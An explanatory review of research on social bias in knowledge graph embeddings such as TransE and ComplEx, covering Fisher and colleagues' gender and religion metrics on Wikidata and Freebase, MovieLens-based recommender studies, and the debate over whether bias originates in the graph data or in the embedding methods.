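# Social bias in knowledge graph embeddings and its effect on recommender systems

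## Knowledge graphs, embeddings and film recommendation

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each of which links two things, such as a person and a profession or a film and its director, by a named relation. Search engines, question-answering programs and recommender systems (software that picks films, products or articles for a particular user) use these graphs. The software often works on an embedding of the graph rather than on the facts themselves. An embedding represents each thing and each relation as a vector, or list of numbers, which a program can use to calculate which missing facts are probable.

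People write the facts in a knowledge graph and rate the films, so both the facts and the ratings can reflect how a society treats people of different genders, ages, religions and ethnic groups. Since 2019 researchers have studied whether these patterns pass into the vectors. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) presented their work as the first on the subject and found that the vectors link bankers with men and homekeepers with women. It is harder to establish whether film recommendations show a comparable bias, and the answer depends on how the system produces them.

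### Triples and link prediction

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Marie Curie, profession, physicist). The same entity can be the head of one triple and the tail of another, which links separate facts into a network.

Three public knowledge graphs appear often in the research. Wikidata, which volunteers edit and the Wikimedia Foundation hosts, opened in 2012 and held about 1.65 billion statements by early 2025. Freebase was an older community database. Google acquired it, then closed it in 2016 and moved part of its data to Wikidata, but extracts from Freebase are still standard test sets. DBpedia, a project begun in 2007, extracts structured facts from Wikipedia.

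All such graphs have gaps, and link prediction is the task of guessing the missing triples from the recorded ones. Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues (2016), in *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction*, give the example of a person whose country of birth is missing but can be deduced from the city of birth. Other guesses are only probable. Someone born in Athens need not have Greek nationality, so a model that fills in nationality from birthplace will sometimes be wrong. Guesses about a person's profession, or about whether a viewer will enjoy a film, are similarly uncertain.

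### How training works

Training starts from random vectors. The program takes a true triple from the graph and makes corrupted versions of it by replacing the head or the tail with a random entity, so that (Marie Curie, profession, physicist) might become (Marie Curie, profession, jockey). A score function then rates the plausibility of the true triple and each corrupted version by combining the triple's three vectors into one number. The program adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the true triple's score relative to the corrupted ones, and repeats this across the whole graph many times.

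How many rivals each true triple faces varies a good deal. In 2013 Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, used a single corrupted triple and trained the model to separate the two by a fixed margin. Fisher and colleagues used 1,000 corrupted triples for every true one, with vectors of 200 numbers, and minimised a loss of this form:

L = −log [ exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(s′)) ]

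Here s is the score of the true triple, and s′ runs over the scores of the corrupted triples. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true triple among all the candidates, and L falls towards zero as that probability approaches 1.

Corrupted triples are made by random replacement, and nobody checks that they are false. Sometimes the replacement produces a fact that is true in the world but missing from the graph, and training then lowers its score. What a graph omits can therefore shape the vectors, as can what it contains. If editors had recorded men's banking careers more thoroughly than women's, training would treat some true statements about women bankers as false.

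### TransE and ComplEx

The best-known score function belongs to TransE, the method that Bordes and colleagues introduced. It treats a relation as a shift: start at the head entity, add the relation's vector, and the result should land near the right tail. In the form that Fisher and colleagues use, the score is a dot product (multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate and add up the results):

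s = (e1 + r) · e2

where e1 is the head, r the relation and e2 the tail. Suppose that a person has the vector (1, 0), the relation "profession" is (0, 2), banker is (1, 2) and painter is (2, 0). Adding the relation to the person gives (1, 2). The score for banker is 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, and the score for painter is 1×2 + 2×0 = 2, so the model's guess is banker. Yet the person's own vector lies closer to painter (a distance of 1) than to banker (a distance of 2). Fisher and colleagues drew from cases like this the lesson that the plain distance between two entities, a common yardstick for bias in word embeddings, is a poor one for knowledge graphs, because the predictions do not depend on it directly.

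Now suppose that the graph lists this person as a painter, and that training compares the true triple with the corrupted one containing banker. The model gives the true triple a probability of only about 5%. One correction with a step size of 0.1 moves all four vectors and changes the scores to 4.0 for banker and 2.8 for painter, cutting the gap from 3 points to 1.2. Two of these vectors represent the professions and are also used to score every other person in the graph, so a correction for one painter slightly changes the predictions for everyone else. This sharing allows an embedding to generalise from known facts to unknown ones, but it also means that a regularity among the people already in the graph can affect the prediction for a person who does not fit it.

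The original TransE used the distance between e1 + r and e2 instead of their dot product, and kept every entity vector at length 1. With that constraint, Euclidean distance and the dot product rank the candidate tails for a given head and relation in the same order. Without it, the rankings can differ because longer vectors can have larger dot products. On an extract of Freebase with 14,951 entities, TransE ranked the correct entity in its top ten 47% of the time, after Bordes and colleagues removed other true answers from the ranking. This was the best result among the methods they compared in 2013.

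ComplEx, which Trouillon and colleagues proposed three years later, uses vectors of complex numbers and the score

s = Re(Σ e1 × r × ē2)

where the sum runs over the coordinates, Re keeps the real part, and the bar flips the sign of the tail's imaginary part. The flip lets the score depend on direction. A single complex number has two components, so an example in two dimensions needs only one per entity: let Ann be 1, Bob be i, and the relation "older than" be i. Then (Ann, older than, Bob) scores 1 and (Bob, older than, Ann) scores −1. DistMult, an earlier method that multiplies ordinary real vectors in the same way, must give both statements the same score. In a test on artificial data with 30 entities, Trouillon and colleagues found that DistMult predicted only the two-way relation correctly, and that TransE also did badly on the one-way relation.

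### Recommending by predicted rating

An embedding can produce film recommendations in two ways. One is to include users in the graph. Users and films are both entities, a rating is a relation between them, and recommendation becomes link prediction. In the general procedure that Gao, Li and colleagues (2020) describe in *Deep Learning on Knowledge Graph for Recommender System*, the system computes a match score between a user and each candidate film, then suggests the films with the highest scores.

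*Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings* (Bose and Hamilton, 2019) treats each possible rating as a separate relation, so that "gave three stars" and "gave four stars" are as distinct as "director" and "country". *EXTRACT* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same idea, with triples of the form (user, rating, film). For a given user and film, the score function gives each of the five ratings a score, and a formula like the one in the training loss converts these scores into probabilities. The predicted rating is the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 10% to two stars, 20% to three, 40% to four and 30% to five, it predicts 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.5 = 3.9 stars.

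For each true triple, Guo and colleagues sampled ten corrupted entities and four corrupted ratings, and held back 10% of the data for testing. Their root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of the error in predicted ratings, was 0.88 stars, compared with 1.26 for untrained random vectors. Bose and Hamilton's unconstrained model reached 0.865. Both teams kept the viewers' gender, age and occupation out of the training data, so anything the user vectors contain about those traits must have come from the ratings.

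RMSE is an awkward measure of a recommender because it counts an error on a film that would never be recommended as heavily as the same error on the film at the top of the list. Two models with the same RMSE can recommend different films, and a change that barely affects RMSE could still reorder the list.

### Recommending by film similarity

The alternative is to leave viewers out of the embedding. The film vectors come from an outside graph such as DBpedia or Wikidata, using TransE or another method such as RDF2vec, and they summarise what the graph records about each film, such as its director, cast, genre or country. The system looks up the films that a user liked and ranks the others by their cosine similarity to these. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right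 angles. If a viewer liked a film at (1, 2), a candidate at (2, 4) has similarity 1 and a candidate at (2, 0) has about 0.45, so the first ranks higher.

Bias would have to enter these two designs at different points, so a finding about one does not necessarily apply to the other. If viewers are entities in the graph, each has a vector fitted to that person's ratings, and someone with access to the vector might be able to infer the person's gender from it, which is called attribute leakage. If the system only compares films, there may be no user vector to inspect, and the social content would be in the graph's descriptions of films and the people who made them.

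Many systems combine ratings and film facts in a single graph, and as of 2026 some also add a language model. In *X-KGRank* (Rajpurohit and Patel, 2026), a graph model trained on ratings ranks the films, and a language model writes the explanation for the viewer, using paths from the graph as evidence for the less popular titles.

### MovieLens 1M

Much of the evidence on viewers comes from one dataset, GroupLens' *MovieLens 1M Dataset* (2003). GroupLens is a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs a public film recommender called MovieLens. The dataset contains 1,000,209 ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. Ratings run from one to five whole stars, and every user rated at least 20 films. Users rated roughly 166 films each on average, so a recommender has to predict ratings for the remaining 96% or so of possible user–film pairs.

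The collection is useful for research on bias because a second file lists each user's gender, age band, occupation and postal code. Gender has two values, age has seven bands from "under 18" to "56+", and occupation has 21 codes, including "homemaker", "programmer" and one for "other" or unspecified. Earlier work commonly fed these details to the recommender to improve its accuracy. Bose and Hamilton, like Guo and colleagues, instead treated them as sensitive attributes, traits that should not influence a prediction, and used them only to test or alter the vectors.

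According to GroupLens, users supplied their demographic details voluntarily, nobody checked them, and the collection leaves out anyone who supplied none. Some of a program's apparent errors in guessing a viewer's gender may therefore be errors in the data. The collection also has no field for religion or ethnicity, so the experiments on film viewers cover a narrower range of traits than those on the people in Wikidata. The viewers are a self-selected group who signed up for a film website in 2000, and it is unclear how well results about them describe the audience of a present-day streaming service.

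### Social bias and popularity bias

Social bias here means that vectors or predictions depend on a sensitive attribute in a way that people judge unfair or harmful. Experiments can show whether the dependence exists, but whether it is unfair or harmful is a moral judgment. For example, a recommender that suggests more cartoons to ten-year-olds than to pensioners depends on age, but few people would object. Fisher and colleagues faced the same difficulty with professions. They declined to fix a list of professions that may legitimately vary with gender, because they held that the answer depends on the application.

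Popularity bias is a recommender system's tendency to favour films that already have many ratings over films that have few. The recommender literature often calls both this and social bias simply "bias", but social bias concerns the treatment of people rather than films. A service that showed everyone the same ten blockbusters would have an extreme popularity bias, but its recommendations would not depend on the viewer's gender.

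Popularity is a strong predictor of which films users have rated in MovieLens 1M. Rajpurohit and Patel hid one film that each user had rated, mixed it with 99 others and scored each ranking by the hidden film's position, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. A baseline built on popularity averaged 0.21, and their full system averaged 0.24. Popularity bias can also contribute to social bias. If one group of viewers supplies most of the ratings, the popular films will largely be that group's favourites, and a system that relies on popularity will tend to suit that group best. An experimenter who finds that women get worse recommendations than men therefore has to work out how much of the gap comes from popularity bias.

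### Where researchers disagree

Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, describe how social bias enters a graph as people build it, how embeddings can exaggerate it, and how applications inherit the result. Researchers disagree about which stage is responsible. Some argue that embeddings learn stereotypes and spread them, others that the bias is in the graph and the vectors only reproduce it. A third group would judge bias by the predictions rather than the vectors. The answer depends on four factual questions: how much film ratings reveal about the viewer, whether the choice of graph changes which films a system recommends, whether some groups of viewers get worse recommendations, and whether removing sensitive information makes recommendations fairer.

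## The view that embeddings learn stereotypes and spread them

A knowledge graph embedding gives each person one vector, which the model uses for every prediction about that person, including gender, profession, religion and nationality. What the vector learns for one of these predictions can affect the others, so an accurate record of someone's gender can influence the prediction of whether that person is a banker. This is the main argument for locating the bias in the embedding. Fisher and colleagues measured the effect on Wikidata and Freebase, and several later teams have reused their metric or disputed it.

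### How gender gets into a guess about profession

In TransE with the dot-product score, training on the triple (Ann, gender, female) moves Ann's vector in the direction of the vector for "female", because that is the change to her vector that raises the score fastest. Likewise, training on a triple in which a woman is a nurse moves the vector for "nurse" partly in the direction of that woman's vector. If most of the nurses in the graph are women, the vector for "nurse" therefore drifts towards "female".

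A toy two-dimensional embedding has male at (1, 0), female at (−1, 0), banker at (0.6, 0.5), nurse at (−0.7, 0.4) and the relation "profession" at (0, 1). The graph records only the gender of Tom and Ann, and training has placed them at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0). If a profession's score is the dot product of its vector with the sum of the person and relation vectors, Tom scores 0.8 for banker and 0.05 for nurse, while Ann scores 0.2 and 0.75. A program that fills in missing professions by highest score would record Tom as a banker and Ann as a nurse, although every fact it learned from may be true.

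Deleting the gender triples would not necessarily help, because other facts indicate gender. Someone who played for a women's football team or lived in a convent is probably a woman, and embeddings can learn the same pattern from those facts.

Fisher and colleagues give two examples of how the pattern could spread. A program that checks new facts before adding them to a graph might be slower to accept that a woman is a politician. Some language models also take graph embeddings as input and could inherit the associations. In film recommendation, the effect would be less direct. A director's gender would affect the director's vector, which would affect the vectors of the films and, through them, the ranking. The paper describes these dangers but doesn't test them, and its experiments involve no film viewers or ratings.

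Sharing a vector makes the leak possible but not certain. If banker were at (0, 0.5), at a right angle to the line between male and female, Tom and Ann would get the same score for it. Researchers have to measure whether real embeddings keep gender and profession apart in this way.

### The precedent in word embeddings

Researchers had already found social bias in word embeddings, which give each word a vector learned from the company it keeps in text. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the direction from "man" to "doctor" resembled the direction from "woman" to "nurse". A year later Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For a single word w, the quantity underlying the test is

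average cosine similarity of w to a set of male words − average cosine similarity of w to a set of female words

A positive result puts the word on the male side. Science words came out more male and art words more female. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) notes that the test consistently reproduced human biases known from the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words and categories. Other researchers then traced harm to programs that use the vectors, including machine translation and coreference resolution (working out whom a pronoun refers to).

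Fisher and colleagues argued against running the same test on a knowledge graph because a person's vector can lie closest to a profession that the model does not predict, as in the earlier example of the banker and the painter. They expected this mismatch to get worse with more complicated score functions such as ComplEx.

### Comparing Barack and Michelle Obama

Their first alternative used the model's own scores. They subtracted the score for Michelle Obama being a zoologist from the score for Barack Obama being one, and repeated this for every profession in Wikidata. A large positive difference was supposed to indicate a male profession.

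The results made little sense. Zoologist ranked first on the male list, with a difference of 8.10, and the top twenty also included supervillain and ballet dancer. Lawyer ranked first on the female list, although Wikidata had 55,205 male lawyers and 5,691 female ones. The female list also included military commander, a profession for which Wikidata had 1,077 men and no women. When the team replaced the Obamas with Donald and Melania Trump, only three of the top twenty male professions (zoologist, entomologist and ornithologist) and one of the top twenty female professions (editor) stayed on the lists.

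Two people differ in much more than gender, so the difference between their scores reflects everything that separates their vectors, including which facts the editors happened to record. Averaging over many couples would remove some of this noise, but the team saw that a gap in the average scores might only show that the model had learned people's actual professions, since more men than women in Wikidata are military commanders. They wanted to know how gender alone affected the model's scores.

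### Nudging a person towards "male"

The metric they settled on keeps the person and changes the gender. It has four steps.

1. Take a person's trained vector and compute how strongly the model scores the person as male rather than female: m = score(person, gender, male) − score(person, gender, female).
2. Find the direction in which m rises fastest, and move the person's vector a small step that way. The step size was 0.01 throughout.
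3. Score every profession again with the moved vector, and record the change from the old score.
4. Repeat for every person in the graph, average the changes for each profession, and rank the professions.

For the female list they swap male and female. Nothing is retrained, so the metric works on ordinary embeddings as other researchers produce them.

In the toy embedding, the direction in which m rises fastest is male minus female, or (1, 0) − (−1, 0) = (2, 0). A step of 0.01 moves Ann by (0.02, 0), from (−0.5, 0) to (−0.48, 0). Her score for banker rises by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and her score for nurse falls by 0.02 × 0.7 = 0.014. By this metric, banker counts as a male profession and nurse as a female one.

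### Why the person drops out

Tom's scores change by the same 0.012 and −0.014, and so would anyone else's. For TransE with the dot product,

m = (person + gender relation) · (male − female)

and its gradient with respect to the person is simply male − female, whoever the person is. Moving the person by that gradient changes the score of a profession by

change = step × (male − female) · profession

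The expression no longer contains the person's vector or either relation, so it has the same value for everyone in Wikidata, and averaging over them changes nothing. Fisher and colleagues correctly say that the metric does not depend on which people the researcher chooses, and they count this as a strength, but it also means that using one person would give the same result.

ComplEx behaves the same way. Its score is also linear in the head entity, so the person cancels again:

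change = step × Re(Σ (male − female) × r̄g × rp × p̄)

Here rg is the gender relation, rp is the profession relation, p is the profession, and the bar flips the sign of the imaginary part. This time the relations stay in the expression, and they could in principle keep gender and profession separate. If the profession relation were zero in every coordinate that the gender relation uses, the nudge would not change any profession score.

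These formulas weaken part of the case against simpler geometric tests. For dot-product TransE, the metric is a projection that measures how far the profession's vector points along the line from female to male. *Bias in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Bourli, 2021) proposed projecting professions onto that line as an alternative that needs less computation, and with this score function the two agree up to a constant. Even WEAT comes close if the researcher compares professions with the entities "male" and "female". In the toy embedding it gives banker 1.54 and nurse −1.74. When the male and female vectors have the same length, WEAT differs from the metric only in dividing by the length of the profession's vector (and by a constant), so it can reorder the professions but cannot move one from the male side to the female side. The example of the banker and the painter shows only that the distance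 from a *person* to a profession is misleading, not the distance from a *gender* to a profession.

The objection is stronger for ComplEx. Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate, with male = 1, female = −1, the gender relation 1, the profession relation i and banker i. Projecting banker onto male minus female gives Re(2 × −i) = 0, which suggests no bias. The metric gives 0.01 × Re(2 × i × −i) = 0.02. The projection misses the association because it leaves out the relations.

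The cancellation also depends on the scoring function. *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Du, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) derives the metric for a version of TransE that uses squared distance, and the person's vector stays in the formula. When the metric is averaged over one fixed set of people, that vector adds the same amount to every profession, so the ranking is the same as the ranking by projection. With unsquared distance, the person's vector can change the ranking. In Bourli's tests, which used unsquared distance on a small Freebase extract, the projection tended to give common professions higher scores, and the metric mostly did not.

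### Bankers, nurses and homekeepers

Fisher and colleagues applied the metric to TransE vectors for Wikidata, leaving out professions with fewer than 20 people. The table gives a selection from their two lists of twenty.

| Profession | Side | Change in score | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military commander | male | 0.128 | 1,077 | 0 |
| Banker | male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
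| Engineer | male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
| Priest | male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Nun | female | 0.174 | 8 | 1,754 |
| Homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Activist | female | 0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 |
| Nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

These lists are far more sensible than the ones from the Obamas, and they follow the counts closely. Whether 0.121 is a lot is harder to judge. Training turned scores into probabilities through exponentials, so adding 0.121 to banker's score multiplies its odds relative to a profession unaffected by the nudge by about 1.13. But doubling the length of the nudge would double the 0.121, so the scores are useful for ranking professions within one embedding but do not measure the size of the bias. Comparing scores between embeddings is also risky because one model's vectors may be longer.

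The team trained both TransE and ComplEx on FB3M, an extract of Freebase. (ComplEx required too much computation to run on the whole of Wikidata.) With ComplEx, the male list included detective, football player and statistician, and the female list included nurse (0.152), flight attendant and socialite. With TransE, the male list included electrician, jockey and statistician, and the female list included nurse (0.075), secretary and "housework". The two methods share twelve of their top twenty female professions but only four of the male ones. Both methods therefore show gender associations, but which male professions appear most biased depends a good deal on the method.

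### Ethnicity and religion

The same procedure works for any attribute in the graph, with two of its values replacing male and female. On Wikidata, Fisher and colleagues compared "Jewish" with "African American". Nudging people's embeddings towards "Jewish" raised the scores for rabbi (0.206), entrepreneur (0.108) and economist (0.104). Nudging them towards "African American" raised the scores for American football player (0.180), boxer (0.101) and rapper (0.094). On Freebase, banker ranked second for "Jewish", at 0.081.

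For religion, they compared Catholicism with Islam. Many of the associations follow from the job titles, such as Catholic priest on one side and imam on the other. But Wikidata also lists "terrorist" as a profession, held by 37 Muslims and one Catholic in the data, and it was associated with Islam with a score of 0.066. On Freebase, the profession most associated with Islam was warlord, at 0.097. A fact-checking program that used these vectors would rate the claim that a person was a terrorist as slightly more likely if the person was recorded as Muslim.

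### The publisher example

The researchers concluded that their method finds biases that a simple count would miss. For example, Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones, yet the metric associated the profession "publisher" with Jewish people, with a score of 0.122.

The example is weaker than it looks because the two groups differ greatly in size. According to a footnote in the paper, Wikidata recorded 1,588 people as Jewish and 16,280 as African American. About 1.0% of the first group were publishers, against 0.11% of the second. Comparing rates instead of raw numbers shows that publishing was roughly nine times as common among the people recorded as Jewish.

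Bourli illustrates the difference between counts and rates with a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 men and 100 women, in which 90 men and 80 women share an occupation. The occupation is slightly male by count but strongly female by rate, since 80% of the women have it and only 9% of the men.

Rates account for nearly all of the ethnicity results on Wikidata. Of the forty professions in the two lists, 37 are listed for the group with the higher rate. One is entrepreneur, where African Americans are again more numerous (66 to 50) but have a much lower rate (0.4% to 3.1%). The three exceptions are restaurateur, academic and pornographic actor, and each involves fewer than ten Jewish people. Restaurateur is listed for Jewish people although the data includes only one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones, and one person is poor evidence that the embedding has learned anything beyond the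 rates.

### Whether the embedding adds anything of its own

Bankers and priests make a better example than publishers. Wikidata has more male priests than male bankers and fewer female ones, so priest should be the more male profession by raw numbers, ratios or rates. The metric instead scores banker as more male, at 0.121 against 0.089 for priest. Fisher and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the graph describes male bankers differently from male priests in some other way, which they could not identify. But the metric does not correct for the length of a profession's vector, so banker may score higher because its vector is longer rather than because it points more towards "male". The paper does not report the lengths.

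Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test in *Diversity matters*. They trained TransE and ComplEx on a Wikidata extract of 22 million triples about people from 13 countries and regions, and applied the metric to each place separately. They then compared each ranking with a count-based one, which subtracts the share of women in an occupation from the share of men. The two rankings disagreed almost everywhere. To measure the disagreement, the team took the top twenty occupations in the count-based ranking and averaged the gap between each occupation's inverse ranks (1/rank) in the two lists. This average cannot exceed 0.18, and it reaches that value only if all twenty occupations fall far down the embedding-based ranking. TransE reached 0.18 for men in the United States and Germany.

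Das and colleagues took this as proof that the embedding algorithm alters the bias in the data, but the two rankings measure different things. Subtracting shares gives a high score only to occupations that many people hold, such as footballer or politician. A job held by a thousand men and no women scores low, while the metric can rank it near the top, as it did with military commander. Bourli found little or no correlation between the metric and how common an occupation was. The two rankings could therefore differ greatly even if the vectors accurately reproduced the graph.

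Their comparison of TransE with ComplEx avoids this problem because it applies the same metric to both. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For the twenty most male occupations, it was zero in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, and no higher than 0.11 anywhere. If every embedding simply reproduced a bias in the graph, the lists should have had more in common.

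Even so, the figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The corresponding similarity between the two methods on FB3M is 0.11 for the male lists and 0.43 for the female lists. Fisher and colleagues dropped professions with fewer than 20 people, whereas Das and colleagues kept any occupation with at least one man and one woman, and vectors for rare occupations are noisy. Das and colleagues also used plain distance in TransE, so the metric was no longer a clean projection.

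If embeddings exaggerate stereotypes, their predictions should be more skewed than the data. Bourli tested this by using embeddings to rank the people most likely to hold each of the most gendered occupations in a Wikidata extract. With TransE, the top ten predictions for female occupations contained 16 percentage points more women than expected from the data, and the top ten for male occupations contained 2 points more men. In the top hundred predictions for female occupations, the excess of women fell to 0.4 points. TransH, a related model that projects entities differently for each relation, gave 8 points more women than expected for female occupations but 6 points fewer men for male ones. These results show some exaggeration, mostly at the very top of the rankings for female occupations, but it is too inconsistent to be called a general property of embeddings.

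### How well the metric tracks the world

*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* argues that researchers in this field often propose new measures of bias without validating them properly. Du and colleagues did run one check, in which they trained TransE on a Freebase extract and compared several measures with the share of men in each occupation in 2018 United States census data. The metric of Fisher and colleagues had a correlation of 0.47 with the census data, which rose to 0.59 when the team averaged men and women separately. A measure based on how accurately the model predicted men's and women's professions had a correlation of 0.67.

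The metric's correlation with the census shows that it picks up real differences in who does which job. This supports the metric, but it is mixed evidence for the view that embeddings are to blame, because embeddings that accurately copied an uneven labour market would show the same correlation.

Du and colleagues also objected that nudging a finished vector is artificial, because training might never produce the result. They instead asked what would have happened if the graph had recorded the person's gender differently from the start. They approximated the answer by dividing the same projection by a term that grows with the number of facts about the person. Changing one fact should make little difference for someone with hundreds of recorded facts, which the nudge ignores. For many journalists, the original metric showed a bias and theirs showed almost none.

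Two other papers focused more on outputs. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reused the metric as one of three in a system for flagging biased relations. *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction* (Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo, 2023) dropped embedding-level measures altogether because they depend on the type of model.

### Two values at a time

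Each run of the metric compares two values of an attribute. This suits gender because the graphs mostly record people as male or female, although a person's entry may be wrong and there is too little data on people who are neither. For ethnicity, religion or nationality, the result depends on which two values are compared. "Jewish relative to African American" is a different direction in the vector space from "Jewish relative to Catholic", and a profession can be on the Jewish side of one but not the other. The label "Jewish profession" therefore means little unless the comparison group is also given.

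Fisher and colleagues suggest comparing one nationality with the average of all the others. They acknowledge that this replaces one difficulty with another, because the result then depends on which nationalities are included in the average and how much weight the small ones get. The vectors for small nationalities are less reliable because they are based on few people.

The research has also stayed close to the original example. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* found that every study of embedding bias it reviewed used occupation as the prediction target, and that most looked only at binary gender. A separate question, more relevant to a film recommender, is whether the vectors link gender with attributes such as awards or the genre of a director's films.

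### Which professions may properly vary

For Wikidata, nun has the highest score on the female list, which also includes soprano, princess and queen consort. Baritone has the highest score on the male list. Few people would want a model to lose the information that nuns are women. The metric cannot distinguish these examples from banker and nurse, because it shows only that the score changes with gender.

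Only 280 of the 6,944 bankers in Wikidata are women, so a program that rates a randomly chosen woman as less likely than a man to be a banker may be right about Wikidata. The objection is moral, because the program judges individual women by a record that past exclusion helped to produce. This matters more in some uses than in others. A program that checks a graph for errors could reasonably flag an entry for a male queen consort. If it also flagged every female banker, editors would spend their time defending true facts about women, and some of those facts might never enter the graph.

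Balancing the data would not solve this either because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, some imbalances are historical facts, such as the absence of female presidents of the United States. A year later, in *Debiasing knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Mittal and colleagues (2020) trained vectors without the sensitive attributes and let the user put an attribute back for approved cases. Someone still has to decide which cases to approve, including whether "soprano" should be one of them.

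## The view that the bias lies in the graph

In the Wikidata entries that Fisher and colleagues used, 96% of the bankers are men. Almost any method that learns from these entries will associate banking with men, so some researchers hold that the fault lies in the data. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021) argue in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased* that the expert who prepares a graph is responsible for making sure it is representative for its purpose. They object to training a model to hide gender instead, because the model only learns to defeat one particular detector, and a stronger one might still find gender in the vectors.

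Errors in a graph can also spread without any embedding. In 2018 a Wikidata user's script wrongly recorded the comic-book writer Stan Lee as dead, and for several days Google's and Apple's assistants reported the death. Neither company confirmed where the error came from, but Radstok and colleagues think it probably came from Wikidata. If embeddings pass on social bias in the same way, correcting the graph should correct the predictions.

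### Retraining on a balanced graph

The team tested this on two small extracts, one from Wikidata with about 39,000 triples and one from DBpedia with about 93,000. They trained TransE and DistMult on each extract and used each model to list the 100 people most likely to hold each of the five most common occupations. They compared the share of women in these lists with the share among people who had the occupation in the data. Then they added women from the full graphs (and removed some men from the DBpedia extract), retrained the models and repeated the comparison.

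They reasoned that if a model favours men only before the data is balanced, the bias comes from the data. If a gap remains afterwards, either the model itself is biased or it has picked up a pattern that the counts don't show. The table gives the percentage of women in the Wikidata extract.

| Occupation | Original data | TransE | DistMult | Balanced data | TransE | DistMult |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
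| Politician | 13 | 20 | 17 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
| Writer | 25 | 25 | 28 | 35 | 75 | 61 |
| Actor | 57 | 62 | 50 | 57 | 67 | 63 |
| Football player | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 92 | 50 |
| Physicist | 2 | 2 | 5 | 27 | 44 | 58 |

Before balancing, the predictions follow the data closely. With each occupation weighted equally, women make up an average of 20% of the data, 22% of TransE's lists and 20% of DistMult's. The paper's own totals for TransE, 9% in the data and 22% in the predictions, are further apart because footballers dominate the first figure, while every occupation contributes about 100 names to the second. After balancing, both models predict more women for all five occupations. This is good evidence that the data drive the predictions.

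This result is weaker evidence that the models merely reproduce the data, because their predictions overshoot it. The average gap between the data and TransE's lists grows from about 3 percentage points to 25, and DistMult's grows from 1 to 16. TransE's list of footballers is 92% women, although the data are evenly split. Both models also predict more women among actors than before, although the share of women among actors in the data hardly changed. Unless that difference is noise, the women added to other occupations must have affected the predictions for actors too.

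Radstok and colleagues suggest that the larger number of people made the predictions more variable. Chance in drawing the names cannot explain the result for footballers, since 100 names drawn at random from an evenly split group would usually include between 40 and 60 women. Variation between training runs might explain it, but the paper gives only one figure for each model and graph. Another possible cause is that the team preferred to add women who shared many relations with the extract and whose facts pointed to entities already in it. This may have made the added women unusually similar to one another and easy for the model to place.

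The paper also treats the surplus of women as a sign that the models are less biased than the data. But a list that is 92% women is as far from an even split as one that is 8% women. The surplus also isn't universal, since women are 57% of the athletes in the balanced DBpedia extract but only 22% of DistMult's predictions.

An earlier attempt at balancing used SMOTE, a technique that creates artificial examples by interpolating between real ones, to generate new vectors for women from existing ones. The predictions stayed unbalanced, probably because the new vectors fell in the same cluster as the old ones, which made that region of the vector space more female but added no women to the others.

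### Editors, schemas and extraction programs

*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* describes how skew enters a knowledge graph through the people who write the triples, the schema that determines what they can record, and the programs that extract facts from text.

Wikidata and DBpedia both depend heavily on Wikipedia, whose authors are mostly white men, and contributors tend to write about what they know. Contributors can also disagree about what counts as a fact. In a 2019 experiment by Gianluca Demartini, they gave conflicting answers when asked whether Catalonia is part of Spain. Demartini's remedy was to ask for evidence and record their backgrounds, so that users of the graph can see where a claim comes from.

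The contents of a knowledge graph depend on which data is easy to import as well as on what interests contributors. Radstok and colleagues found that "researcher" was by far the most common occupation in Wikidata in March 2021, at 20%, which they attribute to bulk imports of data about scientific articles. The second most common place of death was a concentration camp. An embedding trained on the graph learns from both patterns, even though neither reflects a prejudice about researchers or the dead.

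A schema can introduce bias through the categories it offers. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a certain kind of person counts as a terrorist or a protester. Fisher and colleagues found an association between Islam and the profession "terrorist", which could arise only because Wikidata lets editors enter "terrorist" as a profession. *DIVINWD* (Saletti, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikidata may warn an editor about a malformed statement but does not strictly enforce its constraints. It also cites research showing that Wikidata's community has come to model gender more inclusively over time. Leaving gender out of a schema, on the other hand, makes bias harder to measure. Radstok and colleagues found no consistent record of gender in DBpedia and had to look up each person in Wikidata.

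Extraction programs also make errors. *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* describes a test of CoreNLP, a program that finds names in text, on simple sentences such as "<Name> is going to school". CoreNLP made more errors with women's names than with men's. Other programs did worse on average with non-white names than with white ones. A person whose name a program misses may never enter the graph. OpenNRE, which extracts relations, identified spouses more reliably for men than for women, even though more of the women in its data had a recorded spouse.

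Texts also tend to mention what seems unusual. *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata* (Kronk, 2026) found a sexual orientation recorded for only 0.23% of people, three quarters of whom were not heterosexual. Editors evidently usually leave heterosexuality unstated. A model that treated the recorded cases as typical would predict that most people are not heterosexual.

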